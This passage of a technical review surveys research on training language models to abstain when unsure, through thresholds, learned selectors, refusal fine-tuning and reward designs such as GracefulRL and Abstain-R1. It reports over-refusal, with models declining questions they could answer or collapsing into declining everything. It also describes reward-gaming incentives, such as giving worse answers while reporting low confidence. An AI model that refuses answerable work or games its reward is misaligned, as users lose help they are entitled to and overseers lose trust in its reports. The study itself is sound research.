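| 75% | 20% | 91% | 83% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% | 96% |

The added line greatly changed the models' behavior, but the threshold itself had almost no effect. With the rule alone, models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one. The threshold still made little difference when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, which left them only two numbers to compare. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

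Larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were little better at adjusting their abstention to the threshold. Moon didn't test frontier models, but Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that they probably follow such rules more closely.

Fine-tuning one of the models to follow the rule didn't solve the problem. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of the questions when the threshold was 50%, but only 17% when it was 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1%. Moon then added an instruction to keep replies short, which raised the share answered to more than 93%.

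Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers, but the quality of those answers still depends on the calibration data. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system at the 75% threshold scored worse than if it had always abstained. In a separate test on OLMo 3, 100 labeled calibration questions were too few to beat always abstaining at that threshold, but 200 were enough.

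### Training a separate selector

A developer can train a second model to judge the answers, rather than rely on P(True). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with using reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself. Both approaches started from Qwen3-14B.

To produce training data for the selector, the original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and each answer was labeled right or wrong. The selector, a modified copy of the model, learned to predict the label from the question and the answer. Its scores were then calibrated on 500 more questions. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model could answer or reply "IDK". It received a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the threshold stated in the prompt. This is Chow's rule again,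 since answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds τ.

The table shows scores from the reward formula, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The reinforcement learning row shows the best of four variants. None of the systems trained on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches.

| Method | Coverage on TriviaQA | Selective risk on TriviaQA | Score per 100 questions, TriviaQA | Score per 100 questions, NQ-Open |
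|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector on average answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. At the 65% threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for P(True). At 85%, P(True) let through only two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector let through about a fifth of them with an error rate of 11%. Using the same labels to readjust P(True) made no difference, so the extra labels alone don't explain the selector's gain.

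The reinforcement learning results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers couldn't establish that any of the changes they tried helped. One difficulty is that the training compares the reward for each of the model's eight responses to a question with the average reward for the others. If all eight are answers, a higher τ lowers every reward by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. So the model learns how much errors matter only from questions where it abstains in some responses and answers in others. The comparison with the selector is slightly uneven because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run on 504. However, the three selector runs took less than two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took nearly 24.

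On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. Some of the shortfall comes from automatic grading, which rejected some correct answers because of their wording. Correcting a sample of these errors by hand brought the selector's score close to zero but not above it. As with conformal abstention, a threshold that works on one set of questions may not work on another.

The tests by Moon and by Terven and colleagues contain only questions that have answers, so a selector trained on them learns to spot facts that the model tends to get wrong. Its only inputs are the question and the proposed answer. If a user asks for the temperature in Oslo, those inputs don't show whether "3 °C" is a sensor reading or a guess. The selector would also need a record of which tools the model used and what they returned, and training examples where the tools were missing.

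## Can a model learn to decline from examples?

Developers can also train the answering model on examples in which the right response is to decline. A few hundred examples are sometimes enough to make a model decline much more often, but getting it to decline the right questions is harder. Models trained this way in 2023 and 2024 also refused many questions they could have answered. Most of the tests can't show whether a model detected that information was missing or only recognized a style of question.

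### Labels from the model's own mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning needs example responses, so developers must first decide which questions the model should decline. They can test the model and label the questions it gets wrong, or they can label whole categories of questions, such as those about the future. The first method requires an answer key, and developers must repeat it for every model. The second avoids both problems but ignores what the model knows and what it can look up.

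In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answers with the key. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. The trained model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure. Its confidence score combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer, so a system can withhold answers with low scores.

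A single answer is a rough test of what a model knows. On a question with four options, a blind guess will be right a quarter of the time, and each time it is, the question counts as one the model is sure about. In a variant that generally did better, the researchers had the model answer each question ten times and labeled the half with the most varied answers "unsure".

They measured the results by average precision, which ranks a model's answers from most to least confident, calculates the share that are right from the top down to each correct answer, and averages those shares. The ten-question example in the previous section would score 96%. On subjects absent from the training data, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 77% on each of two test sets, compared with 64% and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller models gained little or did slightly worse. On the test set where the large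 model gained most, a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 78%, so much of the large model's apparent gain came from ordinary fine-tuning working badly on it.

The approach has since spread. Zhu, Ma and colleagues call it refusal-aware instruction tuning in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set a stricter standard for knowledge. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each question in TriviaQA, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. The model knew 45% of the test questions by this standard. Their "Idk" (I don't know) dataset pairs each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and every other question with a fixed sentence that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

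After supervised fine-tuning on this dataset, the model declined 84% of the questions it couldn't answer. It also declined 43% of the questions it had answered correctly in all ten attempts.

Preference training reduced this problem. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question. If the model knew the answer, the preferred response was a correct answer and the rejected one was the refusal. If it didn't, the preferred response was the refusal and the rejected one was a wrong answer. DPO minimizes the following loss:

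loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns probability p to a response, and a frozen copy of the starting model assigns it p₀. β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the model shifts probability from l to w, so DPO directly penalizes refusing a known question, while supervised fine-tuning does so only indirectly.

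The table gives percentages of all questions. In the "best of ten" method, a second model trained on the same kind of pairs picks the best of ten responses. The row for always declining is calculated from the labels.

| Method | Answered correctly, TriviaQA | Rightly declined, TriviaQA | Total, TriviaQA | Total, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 37% | 30% | 67% | 61% |
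| Supervised fine-tuning | 29% | 46% | 75% | 70% |
| DPO | 39% | 39% | 78% | 67% |
| Best of ten | 38% | 41% | 79% | 68% |
| Always declining | 0% | 55% | 55% | 75% |

Cheng and colleagues regard the total as the most important measure. On TriviaQA, the trained models have clearly higher totals. The total is misleading on Natural Questions, which none of the models trained on, because a program that always declined would score higher than every method they tried.

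Llama was also trained on labels from the mistakes of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. It declined 78% of the TriviaQA questions with Mistral's labels and 89% with Baichuan's, compared with 65% when it trained on its own mistakes. The total fell from 75% with its own labels to 69% with Mistral's and 62% with Baichuan's. Training on its own mistakes therefore seems to connect a model's refusals to what it knows. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the other models' datasets also contained more refusals, which by itself makes a model decline more.

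### Labels by kind of question

Amayuelas and colleagues labeled questions by kind. Their dataset, Known-Unknown Questions, also includes 3,447 answerable questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, for a total of 6,884. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the full dataset. The example response to an answerable question was its answer. The response to any other question began "The question may be unknown because" and continued with a crowd worker's reason.

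The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The trained model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 80,000 between them, so the training fits on modest hardware.

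A program counted a response as an abstention if the response was similar enough to a phrase on a list, such as "It is difficult to predict". A looser similarity threshold catches more abstentions but also flags more ordinary answers. At one threshold, the share of unanswerable questions the program misses equals the share of answerable questions it wrongly flags. That share is the equal error rate, which is 0 for a perfect result and 0.5 for guessing.

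| Model | Equal error rate | F1 | F1 on SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.451 → 0.252 | 0.545 → 0.788 | 0.469 → 0.739 | 33% → 22% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.309 → 0.275 | 0.742 → 0.742 | 0.659 → 0.615 | 30% → 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.489 → 0.284 | 0.512 → 0.735 | 0.362 → 0.686 | 15% → 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.433 → 0.355 | 0.561 → 0.685 | 0.454 → 0.595 | 25% → 21% |

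The 13B chat model gained the most and slightly outscored GPT-4, which scored 0.762 without this training. But its starting score was very low, given that a program that always abstained would get an F1 of about 0.67 on this dataset. The 7B chat model's F1 didn't improve. After training, both chat models answered about a third fewer answerable questions correctly, possibly because they now expressed doubt about questions they could answer.

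The training also made the 7B chat model express more doubt on other tasks. When copies of it debated multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, the share of responses resembling a phrase on the list rose from 6% to 14% on a test of common sense. One copy objected that the question "What is the process of going somewhere?" was too vague, but still picked the right option. The debates still produced more correct answers than before the training, so some extra doubt was harmless or even useful there.

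The strong transfer to SelfAware may overstate what the models learned, because the answerable questions in both datasets come from the same three sources. A model could do well on both by answering anything that resembles a quiz question and expressing doubt about everything else. Training took effect after only about 256 examples for the base models and 512 for the chat models, which would make sense if they were learning such a simple rule.

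Labels by kind can also be wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that 17.2% of the labels in AbstentionBench's version of this dataset look suspicious. One question is about how new technology for reaching extreme ocean depths will affect marine archaeology. The dataset labels it as one that models should decline, but all four models in the study reasonably discussed the likely effects. The dataset also labels some badly underspecified questions answerable and gives each a single narrow answer. A model trained on such labels learns to refuse useful discussion and to guess at missing details.

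### HonestLLM

An honest refusal can still be unhelpful. In one HoneSet-style request, a user asks for the real-time subscriber count of a YouTube channel. Gao and colleagues wanted the model to explain that it can't see live data and then help the user find the number. They tried a prompting method and a training method to get this kind of response.

The curiosity-driven prompting method has three steps. The model first answers the query as usual. It then examines the query again and lists anything that is unclear or that it would need in order to answer. Finally, it receives the query, its first answer and this list, and writes a new response that states the model's limits and offers practical guidance.

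A language model judged whether each response was honest. With the curiosity prompt, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were honest on all the queries. The share of honest responses rose from 61% to 87% for Llama 3 70B and from 43% to 84% for Llama 2 7B. The method used about 174 extra tokens per query. *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (Ho and Fan, 2025) added two steps in which the model criticizes its new response and then revises it. Across ten newer models, this raised a combined score for honesty and helpfulness by only 1.4% to 4.3%, so most of the benefit comes from the original three steps.

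That combined score, called H², runs from 1 to 10. It depends mainly on how well the response explains its limits and guides the user, and less on any solution it offers.

For the training method, Gao and colleagues collected ordinary responses and responses to the curiosity prompt, had a language model judge them, and formed pairs for DPO. They found that teaching honesty and helpfulness together worked poorly, so they split the training into two stages of 1,000 pairs each. Let h(y) be 1 if response y is honest and 0 if it isn't, let s(y) be its combined score, and let t be a threshold. The rules for selecting a pair are:

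- Stage one: |h(y₁) − h(y₂)| = 1 and max(s(y₁), s(y₂)) < t
- Stage two: h(y₁) = h(y₂) = 1, s(y₁) ≠ s(y₂) and min(s(y₁), s(y₂)) > t

Stage one pairs an honest response with a dishonest one, and neither is very good overall. The researchers left out pairs with a large gap in quality because they expected the model to have trouble learning from them. In stage two, both responses are honest and good, and the model learns to prefer the better one.

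The next table shows the results on 120 test queries. The third row is for the model trained on the pairs from both stages at once.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, honest | Llama 3 8B, H² | Mistral 7B, honest | Mistral 7B, H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 4.98 | 32.5% | 3.31 |
| Stage one only | 62.5% | 5.52 | 58.3% | 4.64 |
| Both stages at once | 82.5% | 6.58 | 79.2% | 6.73 |
| Stage one, then stage two | 91.7% | 8.23 | 85.8% | 7.43 |

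The two-stage training raised the H² score by 65.3% for Llama and 124.7% for Mistral. These figures use the value of t that gave each model its best score on the test queries (6 for Llama and 5 for Mistral), so they are probably a little flattering. The H² scores by category, before and after the two stages, were:

| Category | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Latest information with external services | 2.90 → 8.05 | 2.90 → 6.40 |
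| Professional capability in specific domains | 5.25 → 6.50 | 3.40 → 5.75 |
| User input not enough or with wrong information | 8.70 → 9.15 | 6.30 → 8.00 |
| Modality mismatch | 1.60 → 8.40 | 2.00 → 7.95 |
| Interactivity sensory processing | 4.00 → 8.40 | 1.70 → 7.65 |
| Self identity cognition | 7.30 → 8.85 | 4.60 → 8.85 |

Both models improved a lot on live information, and the order of training mattered. Llama scored only 4.15 in that category when it trained on both stages at once. Professional questions ended up with the lowest score in both models. They often look like any other question, whereas it is obvious what the model lacks when someone requests a real-time count.

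All the HoneSet queries were meant to be beyond the model's abilities, so these scores don't measure over-refusal. After fine-tuning, one model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, barely changed (51.4% to 51.8%), and its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 7.7 to 7.3. Neither test checks whether the model now declines answerable questions that resemble HoneSet's. Language models also chose the training pairs and graded the results by the same criteria, so some of the gain may come from matching a model judge's preferences.

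### Abstention data in K2-Horizon

Developers now include such examples in much larger training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. For their abstention data, a language model writes short factual questions about passages from public sources. Further checks remove questions that are badly worded or whose answers the passage doesn't support.

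Another language model then reviews every question. If the answer depends on a particular source, such as the calories in a product, the model replaces the answer with "[IDK]". It does the same for changeable information without a clear date, such as a current statistic or policy. General facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. The label depends on the kind of question, since a correct answer is available for every question.

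K2-Horizon's developers generate four responses to each question, using a prompt that allows abstention. They keep fully correct answers and abstentions, and discard responses that are wrong or only partly right. The same question can therefore appear in the data with both an answer and an abstention. This filtering avoids teaching the model to guess, but some abstentions may reflect gaps in the knowledge of whichever model wrote the responses. The developers used responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 for most of the fine-tuning data. If the abstention data also came from those models, it has the weakness that Cheng and colleagues found in labels from other models.

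The table shows the largest model's results on AA-Omniscience over the course of its later training. "Non-hallucination" is 100% minus the hallucination rate defined earlier. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Correct | Non-hallucination | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 23.5% | 15.1% | 65% |
| Expert trained with rewards | 23.8% | 20.8% | 60% |
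| After merging with other experts | 24.5% | 34.9% | 49% |
| After final supervised fine-tuning | 23.0% | 74.7% | 19% |

Wrong answers fell by more than two thirds with almost no loss of correct ones, a much better tradeoff than in the Known-Unknown Questions experiment with chat models. Most of the improvement came with the final supervised fine-tuning. The 32- and 36-billion-parameter models reached about 70% non-hallucination without any reward-based training, which also suggests that examples produced most of the improvement.

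The abstention data's contribution to this is unknown, because the final stage used 330 billion tokens of many kinds and the developers report no run without the abstention examples. The prompt they used to generate the responses also comes from AA-Omniscience, so the model had trained in the test's format. Since every question in that test has an answer, the scores don't show whether the "[IDK]" labels for information that can change had their intended effect.

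### A judgment or a set phrase?

The trained models do more than repeat a memorized sentence. On questions about invented entities, the DPO model of Cheng and colleagues occasionally reworded its refusal, and the models of Amayuelas and colleagues learned to give reasons. It is harder to determine what triggers the refusal.

The best evidence of real judgment comes from labels based on the model's own mistakes. The known and unknown questions in the Idk dataset come from the same quiz, so their style does little to distinguish them. The supervised model still declined unknown questions about twice as often as known ones. It may have relied partly on how obscure the names in a question were, but obscurity is a reasonable indication of whether it had learned the answer.

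Labels based on the kind of question provide weaker evidence, because a trained model could rely on the same clues that make word counts work so well on Known-Unknown Questions and SelfAware.

Testing a model on several wordings of the same question would help settle this, but the main tests in these studies used new questions. Moon's experiment with OLMo 3 is discouraging because simply instructing the fine-tuned model to keep replies short made it answer nearly every question.

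The tests on unfamiliar kinds of question are not very demanding either. Cheng and colleagues' supervised model, trained only on trivia, declined 98% of the questions about invented entities. But the untrained model already declined 92% when told to say "I don't know", and the test included no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. None of these experiments trained a model on trivia and then tested it on both answerable and unanswerable questions about live information.

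For such questions, the training examples should also vary what the model has access to. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) moves in this direction by training models that receive retrieved documents. The example response is a refusal only if the model lacks the answer even with the documents. K2-Horizon's labels depend only on the question. They teach the model to decline a question about a current statistic, which is right when it has no tools, but other parts of its training teach it to search the web. A better dataset would include the same question twice, once with a working search tool and an answer, and once with no tool and a refusal. Because the wording is identical, the model could learn the difference only from what it had access to.

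## Can a model learn to decline from rewards?

A model can learn to decline from rewards, but the simplest reward is unstable and can produce a model that almost never declines or one that declines everything. Researchers have found more reliable rewards and tested most of them by training models on questions that have answers. This teaches a model to recognize when a question is too hard for it. To learn to recognize questions that the available information doesn't settle, a model generally needs to train on such questions, and fewer experiments included any.

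### Three payoffs

The hallucination tax experiments rewarded abstention only on questions labeled unanswerable. A ternary reward does not need these labels. On every question, the reward is highest for a correct answer, lower for an abstention and lowest for an error.

One reward scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. Another gives 1, c and 0 for the same outcomes. Adding λ to each payoff in the first scheme and dividing by 1 + λ gives the second, with c = λ/(1 + λ). By Chow's rule, an ideal model would answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c.

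Training doesn't take a model straight to that ideal. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, the model writes several responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. The model's learning therefore depends on which responses it happens to write, and those responses change during training.

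### Answering better or giving up

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how sensitive the result is to the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered.

Suppose k of the n responses in a group are abstentions, and each answer is right with probability p. The average advantages are:

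- abstention: (n − k)/n × [λ − p(1 + λ)]
- answer: k/n × [p(1 + λ) − λ]

The two brackets are equal and opposite, so every group that contains both kinds of response favors the same kind on average. The critical penalty is λ = p/(1 − p), which is 2.34 for p = 0.701. Training favors answering below this penalty and abstaining above it. The researchers trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and highest. The second column is calculated from the penalties.

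| Penalty for an error | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstained on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of critical) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8 times critical) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times critical) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times critical) | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

The model had abstained on 2% of problems before training, so the two lower penalties changed almost nothing. At the highest penalty, an ideal model would still answer every problem it had more than a 90% chance of solving, but the trained model abstained even on problems the original model had solved in all eight attempts. It had learned that answering generally earned less reward than abstaining, but not which problems were exceptions.

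At 1.25 times the critical penalty, abstaining had the higher expected reward at first, but the model kept answering. Its accuracy on the training problems rose past 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering had the higher expected reward. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy rose to only 77% and 80% in the two runs before the model stopped answering, short of the 90% needed for answering to be the better choice. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and attempts dying out.

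Their best evidence for the race comes from a logic task, in which a model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from some facts, or show that it didn't. The unproved claim earned a small, certain reward, as abstention does. The researchers compared nine pairs of runs, just below or well below the threshold for honest answers to survive. In each pair, one run rewarded only valid work and the other gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start. Five of the runs that rewarded valid work ended up mostly honest and two were undecided, while all nine random runs collapsed. Improvement therefore seems to be what prevents collapse, although the researchers didn't try random rewards in the abstention experiment.

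The race also suggests starting with a reward that favors attempts and making it harsher once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained on one reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, while a model trained on this schedule stayed at least 67% honest under the same reward. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test the schedule on abstention, but they mention a related method, KARL, which has separate stages for exploration and calibrating abstention.

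The useful range of penalties in the abstention experiment looks narrow. The model trained at 1.25 times the critical penalty abstained selectively, on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest, but it still answered most of the hard problems. All the problems had answers, so the experiment tested only whether the model could learn that a problem was too hard for it.

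### Why a silent model stays silent

Training often includes a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this penalty can fail to stop a model from abstaining on everything.

Let the model answer a question with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a number that training adjusts, and let q be the chance that its answer is right. Answering earns m = q(1 + λ) − λ on average. If v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the anchor, the push on v is:

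σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the bracket comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. As the model answers less often, v drops and the anchor's term grows, but the factor shrinks much faster, so the reward and the anchor both have less effect on the model.

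A collapse also depends on the language model using the same parameters for all questions. If each question had its own v, training would settle where the bracket is zero, at v = v₀ + m/β. With a weak anchor, the model would then answer the questions where m is positive and abstain on the others, as it should. With shared parameters, if answering everything loses points on average, the penalties on hard questions also lower the model's tendency to answer easy ones.

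A developer who watches only the average reward could easily miss the collapse, because the reward improves throughout. The average starts below zero and climbs toward zero, which is the reward for a model that never answers.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions that the model usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering questions it could answer.

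In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, which is longer than most developers would wait, and then recovered. The experiments made a collapse likely because they used a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points. They also required the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so it remains unclear how well the theory describes refusals in free text.

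Standard GRPO adds another problem because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model that almost always abstains writes G responses, of which one is an answer and the rest are abstentions with a reward of 0. After the division, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In a group of eight, that is ±2.65. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

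### A reward that keeps its signal

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* introduces GracefulRL, which keeps the ternary payoffs but changes the quantity that training maximizes. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities that the model succeeds, falls back on abstention or makes an error. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward:

p_S + c × p_F

GracefulRL maximizes this instead:

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

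The first term rewards success, and the second rewards any outcome except an error. At c = 0 the reward depends only on success, and as c approaches 1 it depends mostly on avoiding errors.

A small adjustment to the model changes p_S by an amount proportional to p_S, so if the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, success has only a thousandth of its full influence on ordinary training. The logarithm cancels this small factor because the derivative of log p_S is the derivative of p_S divided by p_S. The researchers prove that the ordinary gradient shrinks to zero as a model approaches always abstaining, while GracefulRL's doesn't, provided some adjustment to the model would still make success more likely.

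If a group of responses contains N_S correct answers and N_F abstentions, the method gives each correct answer (1 − c)/N_S + c/(N_S + N_F), each abstention c/(N_S + N_F) and each error 0. (A small constant in the denominators keeps the weights from growing too large.) For example, when c = 0.4 and a group of eight has one correct answer and seven abstentions, the correct answer gets 0.6 more than an abstention. The gap shrinks to about 0.09 if there are seven correct answers and one abstention. The ordinary reward would make it 0.6 in both cases, so GracefulRL gives relatively more weight to rare successes.

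The proof applies to the exact gradient, not to an estimate from a few responses. If every response in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question, just as in ordinary training.

The logarithm also changes the model's optimal behavior. If q is the probability that an attempt at a question succeeds, the objective is highest when the model always attempts questions with q of at least c and attempts others a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. At c = 0.8, the optimal model would answer 40% of the time when it had an even chance of being right, whereas under Chow's rule it would never answer. GracefulRL therefore trades some strictness for stability.

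This exchange can be worthwhile. In tests with c = 0.4, an ordinary policy-gradient method made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the model answered 21% correctly and abstained on 58%. The researchers also trained a single model at five values of c, each with its own prompt instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8, so that users can choose the level of caution after training.

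On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 79.1% of problems wrong at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that the cautious model solved at most 18% of the problems, so at least a third of its answers were still wrong. That is a large improvement, but it is well short of the 80% accuracy that Chow's rule would require at c = 0.8.

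Every training problem had an answer, so the model was learning to recognize problems that were too hard for it. On AbstentionBench, where many questions can't be answered at all, the model's average F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Caution learned on hard mathematics carried over to some extent. But a program that always abstained would score about 0.67 if half the questions were unanswerable, so the average doesn't show how well the model distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

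The researchers' Minesweeper experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can recognize missing evidence, because the visible numbers on the board aren't always enough to determine which squares are safe. A model could win, hit a mine or play safe until its turns ran out. The model trained with GracefulRL at c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained with a similar method that rewarded only wins won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Caution also improved the success rate in this experiment, perhaps because a model that avoids risky moves survives long enough to find safe ones.

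### Rewarding honest confidence

Another way to avoid collapse is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method by Damani and colleagues, does this. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the reward is:

y − (y − s)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model states confidence s and is right with probability p, its average reward is p² − (s − p)². Stating the true probability, s = p, maximizes this at p². Because p² grows with p, the reward also favors more accurate answers. A developer can then choose a threshold and withhold answers with lower confidence.

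Che and colleagues show why the reward needs a separate correctness term, y. Without it, a calibrated model would lose p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.21 for a question it gets right 30% of the time and 0.09 for one it gets right 10% of the time. A model could then increase its reward by giving worse answers and accurately reporting low confidence in them. Even with the y term, the incentive to improve is very weak when p is close to zero, so Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

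They tested a reward of this kind, with twice the weight on correctness, on the same mix of questions that had made the penalized model collapse. This time the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's hidden state with a small added component, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to state its confidence in words.

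In the GracefulRL tests, RLCR with a threshold solved fewer mathematics problems than GracefulRL at the same error rate. Both sets of tests measured whether a model could recognize questions that were too hard for it. In principle, RLCR could also handle unanswerable questions, because if no answer counts as correct, the best confidence to state is zero. The model would need such questions in its training data to learn this.

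### Does the abstention reward do the work?

Some ternary rewards don't cause a collapse. TruthRL, one of the best-known methods, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Che and colleagues give two reasons why it may have avoided collapse. Dividing by the standard deviation can't change a penalty that is already 1, and answering every question scores worse than abstaining only if the model is wrong more than half the time, which may not have been true of the training questions.

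Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether TruthRL teaches a model when to abstain. Using three models and three sets of factual questions, they compared it with a threshold on the original model's confidence, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. On average, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using a threshold based on semantic entropy. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, but only because its training had improved its answers.

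The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and used a probe to withhold doubtful answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Adjusting the probe's threshold also easily changes how often the model answers, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining barely did. A developer may therefore gain little by including abstention in the reward for factual questions that are too hard for a model. The tests don't show whether this is also true of questions that can't be answered from the information given.

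### Rewards for naming what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, designed a reward for those questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first on 4,600 example responses and then with GRPO on mathematics problems from the hallucination tax dataset, about 30% of them unanswerable. The reward depends on the label:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
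| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" and what is missing | −1 | 1 |

The model also earns 1 for following the required format. A second language model decides whether the explanation matches a reference.

This reward discourages a model from abstaining just because a problem is hard, since even a wrong answer to an answerable problem earns more than "I don't know". Suppose the model thinks a problem has a chance u of being unanswerable, and it couldn't solve the problem even if it were answerable. If it can name the gap, abstaining earns 2u − 1 on average, so it should abstain when u is above 50%. If it can't, abstaining earns only 1.3u − 1, and u has to be above 77%. The extra 0.7 for naming the gap therefore makes the model look for a specific reason to abstain. A ternary reward would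 treat answerable and unanswerable questions alike, since every answer to an unanswerable question is an error.

The table shows the results on a test of about 2,900 questions, drawn from AbstentionBench and the hallucination tax dataset.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
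| Original 3B model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Example responses only, no rewards | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
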